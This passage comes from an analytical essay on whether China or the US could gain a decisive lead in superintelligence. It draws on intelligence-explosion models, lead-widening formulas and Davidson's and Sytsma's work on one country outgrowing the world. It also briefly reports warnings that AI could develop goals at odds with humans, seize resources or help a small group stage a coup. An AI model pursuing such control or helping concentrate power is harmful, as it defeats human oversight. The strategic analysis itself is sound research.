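This is good evidence that dictatorships can innovate, but it doesn't apply easily to superintelligence. Facial recognition improves with pictures of faces, which the Chinese police have in large numbers, but frontier labs need other kinds of data. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from raw text, will fall from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while post-training, which uses specialised data to teach particular skills, will rise from about 5% to 55%. Surveillance footage doesn't help much with post-training, and Chinese labs still buy specialised data.

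The Party's interest in security AI has kept growing. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Fu Xiaoqiang, the head of a think tank linked to Chinese intelligence, called for a national network that would use AI to detect risks in real time. He also wanted more central Party control and less dependence on foreign technology. But RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study of Chinese police and security journals and planning documents, found that local officials still have strong incentives to manipulate the data such systems use, so better software has not solved country B's problem with bad news.

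Money, chips and a large home market appear to matter more than political systems in determining which country leads in AI. France has elections, a free press and good mathematicians. In Epoch's data, the model that its leading AI company, Mistral, released in May 2025 scored 134.9, while one that China's Alibaba had released about a week earlier scored 139.4. Two models are weak evidence, but if liberal institutions were enough to put a country ahead, Europe would probably be ahead of China.

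China's largest obstacle is the export restrictions imposed by a foreign government. Its political system is part of the reason for those restrictions, and probably helps to keep Chinese researchers abroad, so it has some effect on the race. But China could overcome these handicaps with its own lithography machines, without first becoming a democracy.

### Whether China is trying to be first

China's leaders clearly think AI is important, but what they want from it is harder to establish. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article on AI competition in the Party journal *Qiushi*, Yu (2026) presents AI development as a strategic question for the country. Mint reported in September 2026 that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, had called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States.

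On one reading, China's leaders want a richer and better-run country, and superintelligence is an American obsession. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, argue that global dominance drives China's AI policy less than an inward-looking wish to fulfil its own ideals. They work at a Chinese university, which may limit what they can publish about the government's motives. But their argument has some support in the official recommendations for the next five-year plan, which call for an edge in the industrial application of AI (quoted in Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *Why Should the "AI Plus" Initiative Be Fully Implemented?*, 2025).

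Some of the companies are more ambitious. Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself. OhmyNews reports that part of the $5 billion will go towards a "fully self-training" system, and that Tang thinks safety debates held before anyone has reached AGI may still be low-level. But he has promised to spend billions of dollars on safety, including research into how AI makes decisions. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

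jacquesthibs concludes that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. This distinction may not hold for long. A company that succeeds in building AI that trains its own successors could reach superintelligence whether or not that was the stated goal.

The Party has begun to discuss the possibility too. In mid-November 2026, the Party journal *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and some Chinese readers read the phrase (智能爆发) more loosely as an "intelligence burst". The article doesn't call for anyone to slow down.

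The warning had precedents. China's internet regulator wrote in 2025 that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources on its own and compete with humanity for control. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. But in September a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering". In November *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, in Global Times, ridiculed the suggestion that Beijing would panic and clamp down on its own companies.

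These statements are compatible if China's leaders fear both losing control of AI and falling behind in it. American officials seem to have much the same fears. Despite the marathon theory, China could still join a sprint, because its government can change its mind quickly and has already reacted to American advances. When Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws in software, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it, and within months Z.AI claimed to have done so.

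### How likely a non-Western first mover is

China could get to superintelligence first in several ways. Regulation, an accident or a collapse in investment might delay American labs by more than their lead. Somebody might discover a method that needs far less computing power, which would make export controls nearly irrelevant. China might learn to make advanced chips in large numbers. It might also steal a model and use it more effectively than the lab that built it, although this looks less likely while China has fewer chips than the US.

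State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, an article on an investor-run site, says a Chinese lab could take first place on a public leaderboard. That might well happen, but it would not show that China was about to reach superintelligence first. A lab can top a leaderboard for a few weeks because of when it released its model.

If superintelligence arrives before 2030, a chance of about one in ten that China builds it first seems reasonable. China's seven-month lag behind the United States has lasted through three years of very rapid progress, and China is unlikely to build a competitive chip industry in the time left. If superintelligence arrives in the late 2030s, about one in three is easier to defend, because a decade is long enough for China to solve its chip problem and for American policy to change several times. Both figures are guesses, and a well-informed person could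 halve or double either of them. They also assume that the lag will still be seven months once AI systems do most of the research.

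## Whether a lead in AI research would widen or fade

China's seven-month lag behind the United States was measured over years when people did most AI research. If AI systems take over that research in one country first, a seven-month lead could mean far more progress than it does now. The lag could also shrink if the follower can copy the leader's advances.

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the time gap between the leading project and the next one with the length of the takeoff, his term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the gap is a few months, the leader completes its takeoff before any other project begins one. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets far enough ahead to dictate to the others. Either outcome is possible for a takeoff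 of intermediate length.

To get a sense of how large the gap might be, he looked at six races between the superpowers.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
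| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

(The fusion bomb's date and gap don't match. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, and the 36 months fit the full two-stage hydrogen bomb it tested in November 1955.)

The Soviet Union came first in two of the six races, so a state with a worse political system can win such a race. Both of its leads were short, though, and the three long ones were American. Six races are too few to establish a typical lead, especially when the leads range from one month to five years.

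A takeoff can produce a decisive lead even if it lasts longer than the gap between the leading project and the next. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. Each project takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover, even though their takeoffs overlap for six months.

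### Calendar months and months of progress

Suppose country B is six months ahead of country A when it hands its AI research over to AI systems, and the research then goes four times as fast. A's researchers still work at the old pace, so A needs six more months to reach the same point. In that time, B makes 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace.

Then A automates its research too, and both countries move at the new speed. A is now behind by 24 months of research at the old pace, which it can cover in six months at the new one. B's lead has grown fourfold in research progress but is still six months in calendar time.

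Both measures matter for domination, because the gap in technology affects who would win a fight, and the calendar gap is how long B has to use its technology before A has it too. Factories, armies and ministries won't all work four times faster just because the laboratories do. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, 24 months of progress at the recent pace is about 28 points, more than three times the gap between the best American and Chinese models in the spring of 2026. But B would have only six months to turn that lead into weapons.

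B's lead grows much less if A learns from B. Suppose half of B's progress leaks to A as B makes it. Each month, B makes as much progress as it used to make in four. A gets two months' worth of that progress and adds one of its own, so it advances by three. A therefore covers its six-month deficit in two months, and B is only eight months ahead when A automates.

In general, if B starts L months ahead, speeds up by a factor s and leaks a share f of its progress, its lead when A automates is

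L × s / (1 + f × s)

months at the old pace. For a lead of six months, this gives:

| Speed-up | Share that leaks | B's lead when A automates, at the old pace | Calendar months until A automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | 9 months | 6 |
| 1.5 | half | 5.1 months | 3.4 |
| 4 | none | 24 months | 6 |
| 4 | half | 8 months | 2 |
| 10 | none | 60 months | 6 |
| 10 | half | 10 months | 1 |

If half of B's progress leaks to A, B's research has to more than double in speed before its lead widens. With that much leakage, no speed-up can put B more than 12 months ahead when A automates. The formula probably exaggerates the effect of leaks, because it assumes that A would not have made the same discoveries on its own. Even so, B may gain more from stopping leaks than from speeding up its research further.

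### The case for a decisive lead in a slow takeoff

Some forecasters argue that the leader could dominate even if the takeoff lasted several years. They reason that during the Industrial Revolution and the century or so after it, a great power thirty years ahead of the others might well have conquered the world. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between four months and three years should have the same effect. A seven-month lead would be equivalent to thirty years if progress were about 51 times as fast.

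The weak point is the assumption that B would keep its calendar lead as progress accelerated. To stay seven months ahead when progress is 51 times as fast, B would need to keep about 51 times as many discoveries to itself as it does now. It could do that if its own secret research caused the acceleration. But if most of the new ideas came from work that anyone could read, A would speed up too, and B's calendar lead would shrink.

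The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is also weak. The German army of 1939 would have terrified Europe in 1910, but its tanks would soon have run out of fuel because nobody then refined enough of it. A country with a thirty-year lead in research may not have the same lead in producing everything its weapons need.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, doubts that a small group could get a decisive lead, according to *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter. He argues that new technologies usually spread because inventors earn more by selling them than by hiding them, and the rest of the world does more research than any small group can. He estimated that a team with a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

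This objection is strong against the idea of a start-up taking over the world, but weaker against the idea of a state doing so. By Christiano's arithmetic, a project with the $285.9 billion that private investors have put into American AI would need to become only about 35 times as productive. A government can also pay for secret research out of taxes for years without selling anything. A state that wants weapons its rivals can't match doesn't have to outproduce them in everything else.

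### How progress leaks

Model weights are the numbers that a system learns in training. If A stole B's weights, it could eliminate B's calendar lead in a day, but it wouldn't learn from them how to build the next system. If the stolen model could do AI research but A could run only a tenth as many copies as B, A's research would speed up by less than B's.

Spies can steal the leading state's methods, but smuggling documents out takes just as long when research speeds up. If the leader's research goes four times as fast and a spy needs three months to get a design out, the leader will by then have made what used to be a year's progress. The state that receives the design also has to be able to use it. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project supplied detailed bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still took 49 months to catch up, partly because it had to find uranium and build reactors.

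A laboratory can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. It can do this with just an account and a great many questions, without breaking into the rival's systems. Distillation transfers some of the rival model's skills but doesn't reveal how the rival trained it, and it works only on models that outsiders can use.

Laboratories also help rivals catch up by publishing research and releasing models that anyone can download, though they could stop at any time. A laboratory that published nothing and kept its best model for internal use would also prevent rivals from training their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation, but it would lose sales and probably some recruits.

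China's seven-month lag dates from a period when American companies sold access to most of their best models. If American laboratories kept their models and methods secret, Chinese teams would have fewer proven methods to copy, and the lag might lengthen even if American research did not speed up.

Secrecy doesn't prevent independent discovery. Cryptographers in British intelligence discovered two of the most important ideas in modern cryptography in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but outsiders worked out the same ideas and published them in 1976 and 1978. A follower in AI would have the further advantage of knowing that its goal is achievable.

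Copying can also become harder as the gap grows. Bostrom compares the follower to a cyclist who has fallen too far behind the other riders to be sheltered from the wind. A country that can't make or buy advanced chips gets little from a stolen design for better ones. A leader that gets far enough ahead may also find it easier to keep its work secret.

### Whether closed states keep secrets better

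China, then an autocracy, kept the most successful secret in Bostrom's chapter. It held its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, and the penalty for revealing the technique or taking silkworms abroad was death. A modern one-party state can likewise forbid scientists to publish or travel, and no newspaper will print their complaints.

But repression also creates informers. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, passed designs for fighter aircraft radar to the CIA from 1979 to 1985. One of his reasons was that Stalin's police had executed his wife's mother and sent her father to a labour camp. The Soviet Union had about as much control over its citizens as any large modern state has had, and these secrets still leaked from inside a military research institute.

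Secrecy also slows the researchers whose work it protects. A scientist who can't find out what failed in another lab may spend months repeating the same mistake. This problem is worse in country B, where people already hide failures from their superiors.

Many of the strongest AI models that anyone can download are Chinese, so China currently shares its AI more openly than the United States does, despite being the more closed country. This makes sense for companies in second place, which gain users by giving their models away and have fewer secrets worth keeping. A Chinese company in first place might keep its models to itself, and its government could make it do so.

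The number of laboratories may matter more than the political system. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* suggests that a single merged project might be easier to protect from theft because there would be fewer places to attack. An autocracy can order such a merger, but a democracy can manage one too, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project in 1942.

Automation could make secrets easier to keep everywhere, because AI systems would do work that now requires thousands of people. Bostrom notes that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe or hire away. He also expects AI to avoid much of the waste caused by people in large organisations pursuing their own interests. That would help B more than A. If B's worst weakness is that its people hide bad news, replacing many of them with AI systems would reduce that weakness, provided that the systems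 report honestly and the leadership believes them.

### How fast AI research could go

Some estimates of the speed-up are very large. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, claims that hundreds of millions of AGIs could compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

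*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports how AI researchers judged the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The typical answer was a 41–60% chance that the argument is broadly correct, much the same as in earlier surveys since 2016. Across several related questions, the median respondent did not expect a rapid acceleration but took the possibility seriously.

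Work that AI can't do limits how much it can speed up research. If people still did a quarter of the work at the old pace, and machines did the rest instantly, research would go only four times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require machines to eliminate 90% of the time research now takes, which includes waiting for chips to run experiments. So evidence that AI does a large share of a laboratory's work doesn't by itself show that the laboratory is moving much faster.

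New ideas also tend to get harder to find, so each improvement may take more research than the one before. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a common economic model that includes this effect:

dA/dt = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Here A is the efficiency of AI systems that do research and k is a constant. The number of chips stays fixed, so making the systems more efficient has the same effect as adding researchers. λ measures how much adding researchers helps, given that some duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

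If two countries follow the same curve six months apart, r determines whether the leader's advantage widens. When β is larger than λ, r is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential. The leader's systems might start twice as capable as the follower's, but that ratio would fall towards one. When r is 1, the ratio stays constant. When r is above 1, the ratio keeps growing, and in the model the leader's capability reaches infinity on a particular date.

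Ord thinks the infinite version is much harder to reach than the equation suggests. In AI research, each system helps to build the next, and he calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined computers speeding up the research that makes them faster. Computing speed doubles in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, and so on, becoming infinite after four years. Suppose, as an illustration, that no doubling can take less than three months. After three years and nine months, the process settles into one doubling every three months. A country six months ahead then has four times its rival's capability, which might well be dangerous, but the ratio no longer grows.

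It seems very likely that each new generation of AI will take some minimum time to develop. Ord notes that changing the software around a model can take seconds, while better methods for the main stage of training take months and a successor to today's most advanced lithography machines could take decades. The faster kinds of improvement will probably run out unless the slower ones also advance. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will automate software research first and chip production last, so the early speed-up would come from the part of AI that is easiest to copy.

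Ord also expects growth to level off eventually, perhaps because training data runs out or because silicon chips can't get much better. If both sides faced the same limit, the leader would reach it first and slow down while the follower was still catching up, so the lead would peak partway through and then fade. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) adds that no particular level of ability makes an AI dominant, so a superintelligence only slightly ahead of its rival may not be able to dominate it.

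Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion. But he warned that even an ordinary tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year, and that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

Measurements of current progress can't settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen. AI systems already help write the code for their successors and run experiments. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that would look like the start of an explosion, but Ord shows that growth can keep accelerating without becoming infinite. Slow growth now doesn't rule out an explosion later either. He suggests that governments require laboratories to report their generation times, which would at least show how quickly each generation of AI follows the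 last.

Estimates that AI research will speed up by a factor of 1.5 or by a factor of ten are both still defensible. Without leaks, a six-month lead would grow to nine months at the lower figure and to five years at the higher one.

### When the follower has more chips

The examples so far give both countries the same speed-up, but AI researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments. Suppose B automates its research first but has few chips, so its research goes only 1.5 times as fast, while A's will go four times as fast once A automates. When A does, B is ahead by nine months of research at the old pace. A then gains two and a half months of such research on B every month, and overtakes it in less than four months.

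If China automated AI research before the United States did, it would probably struggle to keep its lead because it has so much less computing power. A Chinese laboratory could find a better method or steal a better model and still lose the lead within a year. An American lead would be more likely to widen because the United States has more computing power, but it would lose that advantage if China ever had as many chips.

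## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country with a large lead in AI might dominate the world without attacking or threatening anyone. If its economy grew much faster than all the others for long enough, it would end up producing almost everything, and could outspend its rivals combined on weapons, research and bribes.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could affect growth, describes this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He starts with ordinary growth, which in recent history has doubled countries' output roughly every 30 years. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size, so an American economy eight times as big as the British one today would still be eight times as big in a century.

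The relative sizes of economies change if growth accelerates. Davidson expects AGI and capable robots to accelerate growth because a country could then turn its output into workers. At present, a country can use extra output to build more factories, but not to create more people to staff them. With AGI, it could spend that output on chips and robots that do the work, which would raise output again and pay for more chips and robots. A bigger economy could put more into this loop and would therefore grow faster.

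Davidson illustrates the effect with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y is a country's output, Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose country B starts with twice country A's output and grows at 3% a year, while A grows at 1.5%. B's economy is 3.5 times as big as A's after 20 years, 11 times after 30 and 101 times after 33. A few months later B's output becomes infinite, which no real economy can manage, so the equation can describe only part of the path.

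Davidson calculates that economies would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of the world's output. A country that is 50% richer than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both follow the same path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's. He thinks output could eventually double in weeks. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, a country could not become dominant in this way.

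### Getting past half of the world economy

Countries that trade a lot with one another behave more like one large economy than several small ones. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If the countries that produce the other 75% traded freely among themselves, accelerating growth would favour their larger combined economy, and they would outgrow the United States. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of the world's output before it can rely on its size to outgrow the rest.

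Davidson thinks the leader in AI might outgrow the rest of the world, and he compares it with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. An eightfold rise in the American share would take it to 200%, so he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight. That ratio is now 1 to 3, and raising it to 8 to 3 would give the United States about 70% of world output. The same calculation gives China about two-thirds.

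Measuring Britain's rise from 1500 overstates the effect of the Industrial Revolution, which began in the eighteenth century. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that Britain produced about 3% of world output in 1700 and 9% in 1870. If American output grew by the same factor relative to the rest of the world's, the United States would produce only about 52% of world output. Britain also lost its lead to countries that copied its methods, and the United States overtook it in industrial output before 1900.

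A bloc of countries could reach half of world output much sooner than a single country could. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about 50.5%, though they would fall below half without Japan. This is one way a political system could matter, since most rich countries are democracies and many are American allies. China would have to find partners among poorer countries or persuade rich ones to change sides.

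Members of such a bloc might worry about being left behind next. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson finds two replies convincing. A shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single country's government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

No country can make everything it needs, either. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could produce such chips alone. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader that started with more than half the world's output would still have more than half afterwards, and would recover quickly if its economy then doubled every year. He thinks a gradual end to trade is more plausible,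 because the leader's output would never have to fall.

### Keeping the technology at home

Davidson worries most about a different objection, that other countries could copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technologies already invented elsewhere. To outgrow the rest of the world, a leader would have to stop other countries from copying its AI and everything that AI invents. It might guard its software well, but foreign customers could take apart its robots to learn how they are made.

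The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. Suppose American companies have superintelligent AI and German companies have factories, machines and skilled workers. Both sides gain if American AI tells the German workers how to turn their factories into robot factories. But the robots would then build the next generation of robots in Germany. If several American AI companies compete for the German contract, the Germans may also keep most of the profit.

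Washington could ban such deals, but that would make Americans poorer in the short run, and Chinese companies might take the business. Davidson also thinks many Americans would dislike shutting friendly democracies out of trade so that their own country could dominate. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow everyone else only if it had more than half of the world's output, accepted some losses, coordinated its companies closely and tried hard to keep its technology to itself.

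Country B looks better suited to this than country A, because it can order its companies to give up foreign sales. One of Davidson's examples fits this pattern. He thinks the United States might make the effort if a small group staged a coup and used obedient AI to run the government. His other example, which he considers the most likely, is the bloc of democracies united against authoritarian rivals. Its many governments would need to agree on what not to sell, and to keep agreeing while their companies lobbied for exceptions.

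### How long the lead has to last

Even perfect secrecy would not stop rivals from developing the same AI, so the leader would have limited time to turn better AI into more machines, buildings and robots. Davidson estimates that this physical capital would double in about a year just after AGI. At that speed, a country seven months ahead on the same path would have 1.5 times as much capital as its rival. If capital doubled every month, the same lead would give the country 128 times as much.

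He runs a similar calculation for a single company trying to outgrow the world. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that had bought $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a competitor caught up would need to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He would bet against robots copying themselves that fast immediately after AGI. He later added that the nine months should be counted from when AI has finished improving its own software, by which time it could design much better robots. He now finds the scenario more plausible but still unlikely, and a government would have strong reasons to step in.

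Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have resources that no one on Earth could match. Suppose a leader produces 90% of the world's output when space industry becomes practical, and claims 90% of the solar system's resources. Its rivals might later learn everything it knows, but they would still have only a tenth of the resources. If countries claim space in proportion to their output, though, expanding into space doesn't increase the leader's share. A country with 60% of the economy would get 60% of the solar system. Davidson doesn't settle whether the first country to arrive could take much more than its share of output.

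He shows that accelerating growth could give one country most of the world economy, and he identifies the obstacles, but he says little about how strong they are compared with the forces that widen a lead.

### A model of two rival economies

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) built a mathematical model to compare them. He uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. This can happen even if the leader has no weapons and no wish to dominate.

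The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. Each produces a single good with capital and labour, and AI can replace human workers completely. The income gap between them is

Δy = α × Δκ + (1 − α) × (Δx + Δz)

Each Δ is the logarithm of the leader's value minus the logarithm of the follower's, so a gap of zero means the two are equal and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Δy is the gap in income per person, and Δκ is the gap in capital per person. Δx is the gap in technology, meaning how productive each unit of labour is. Δz is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI labour each economy has added to its human workers. The capital share, α, is about 0.3 in most rich countries.

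Suppose the leader, B, has five AI workers per human worker, A has only one, and each AI worker does as much as a person. B then has three times as much labour per human as A, because it has six workers for each human and A has two. If B's technology also makes each worker twice as productive, B has six times A's effective labour per human, and Δx + Δz = ln 2 + ln 3 = 1.79. With equal capital per person, Δy = 0.7 × 1.79 = 1.25, which makes B about 3.5 times as rich.

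B's workers are now short of equipment, so investing there pays well. If capital adjusts fully, B ends up six times as rich as A. Sytsma considers a fast version, in which capital adjusts at once, and a slow one, in which it adjusts through gradual saving. In the slow version, with equipment wearing out at 10% a year, B would be about 4.6 times as rich after ten years. Slow investment delays the income gap, but the gaps in technology and deployment still grow.

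Three equations describe how those gaps change:

dΔx/dt = φ + λx × Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

Δh is the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and power supplies. The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts three months to two years before fading. After that, the outcome depends only on the other terms.

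The three λs describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means that the gap tends to close as the follower copies, catches up or builds. If λx is −0.14, the technology gap halves every five years. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. Whether λx is positive is therefore the same question as whether r is above 1 in Ord's equation for AI research, except that λx also accounts for copying.

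β measures how much a country learns from using AI, and ρ how much better AI encourages wider use. Together they form a loop, in which companies that use AI produce data and experience that improve it, and the improvements win more users. Hardware limits this loop, because a country can't learn from AI that it has no chips to run. When planned deployment runs ahead of hardware, τ slows it down. Finally, μ measures how much of a lead in income the leader turns into a lead in hardware.

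When there is enough hardware, the technology and deployment gaps close only if

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

The second condition compares the forces that close the gaps, λx times λz, with the strength of the learning loop, β times ρ. In one of Sytsma's examples, AI progress has stalled, so λx and λz are both −0.25, while β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The closing forces are 0.0625 and the loop is only 0.005, so the follower catches up. In another, λx and λz are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The loop, at 0.81, far exceeds the closing forces, at 0.04, so the lead widens even though AI doesn't improve itself and the follower copies quickly.

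When hardware is scarce, a different loop takes over. A richer leader buys more hardware, uses more AI, learns more and becomes richer still. With fast capital, the lead widens if

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

A chip shortage could help either side, because it slows the leader down but also gives an advantage to whichever country can afford to build more chips.

### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges and recorded the income gap after 20 years.

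| Leader's head start | Gaps close (fast / slow capital) | Leader 100 times as rich, fast capital | Leader 100 times as rich, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

To open a hundredfold gap in income in 20 years from a level start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If it then spent 10% of its income on AI hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire income. In the remaining runs, the lead kept widening but stayed below a hundredfold. It was usually small, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

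The length of the head start had almost no effect on whether the gaps closed, but it did affect how large a widening gap had become after 20 years. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx and took about ten years on average to get there. Nearly all the others came from the hardware loop and took longer. The learning loop alone produced only two such runs, partly because fast-growing deployment tends to run out of hardware.

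These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they aren't probabilities of domination. He drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about five runs out of eight. Within his ranges for the other parameters, any positive λx makes the lead widen, so his choice guaranteed that more than 60% of the runs would diverge. The same equations would have given a much more reassuring result if he had drawn λx from −0.50 to 0.30.

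The published counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 should have had a negative λx, and 82 of those (5%) reached it. If λx has an even chance of being positive, about 42% of runs would reach a hundredfold gap. If the chance is one in ten, about 13% would. These figures still depend on the ranges used for the other parameters, but they show how much the result depends on whether λx is positive.

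The top of the range for λx also seems high. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He assumed that automated research would make this four times as fast for the leader, an increase of three times the original rate. He also assumed that half of software progress counts towards technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after others copy the leader. That gives 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.5.

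The calculation yields a constant difference in growth rates, but in the model λx multiplies the technology gap, so the difference keeps rising as the gap widens. When λx is 0.5, a 10% technology lead becomes a hundredfold lead in less than eight years, without any contribution from deployment or hardware. The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its AI research. A follower seven months behind would presumably automate its own within a year or so unless somebody stopped it, but the simulations hold λx constant for 20 years.

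β and ρ have a similar problem. Sytsma drew both from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence on their size. Their product is then 0.25 on average, while the closing forces, λx × λz, can never exceed about 0.11 when λx is negative. With plentiful hardware, the ranges therefore favour divergence even without self-improving AI. His assumptions also leave out trade, alliances and loss of control, and he points out that if followers copied more as they fell further behind, the gap might stop at some large size.

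Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still avoid falling a hundredfold behind once the leader was five times as rich. The most effective policy was a strong set of denial measures, such as export controls on chips combined with limits on the leader's ability to build data centres. It prevented the hundredfold gap in only 11.5% of runs with a positive λx, and otherwise delayed it by a little over a year. It succeeded in 92.8% of the other runs, but there were only about 80 such runs.

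Part of this contrast comes from how he defined the policy. Even the strong package lowers λx by just 0.06, so a λx of 0.3 falls to 0.24 and the lead keeps widening. A policy that cut λx by much more, perhaps by keeping the leader short of the chips it needs for research, would do much better in the same model. Early action also helps. When the follower acted well before it was five times poorer, strong denial worked in about a quarter of the cases with a positive λx.

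I would not be right to dismiss the model because its inputs are guesses.

The equations still show which conditions must hold for a lead to widen, and governments can track several of the quantities involved, such as hardware spending and the speed of adoption.

### Inventing AI and using it

In the income equation, deployment counts as much as technology. If country A's AI is half as good as country B's but A uses three times as much AI labour, A ends up 1.5 times as rich as B once capital has adjusted. So the country that builds the best AI may not gain the most from it.

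In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that states rise by spreading a broadly useful technology through their whole economy, even if other states invented it or dominate the newest industries. Before the First World War, German companies led the world in chemicals, and European scientists did much of the early work on electricity. But the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes largely to how widely its industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. The country had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could put the new machines to work.

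His more recent example is Japan. In the 1980s, Japanese companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. But the United States spread computers more widely through its economy, and Japan never overtook it. In both cases, new technology took decades to spread through the economy, and its spread depended on the skills of many people outside the leading companies.

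Ding's history is a good reason to doubt that a seven-month lead in a laboratory would soon make a country rich, but it is a weaker guide to what happens after AGI. In his cases, countries were short of people who knew how to adapt a technology to a particular factory or office, and AGI could do much of that work itself. A country with millions of AI engineers would not have to wait for its universities to train human ones, though it would still have to wait for construction and permits, and for customers to trust the results. Adoption would therefore probably be faster than in Ding's cases but much slower than progress in software.

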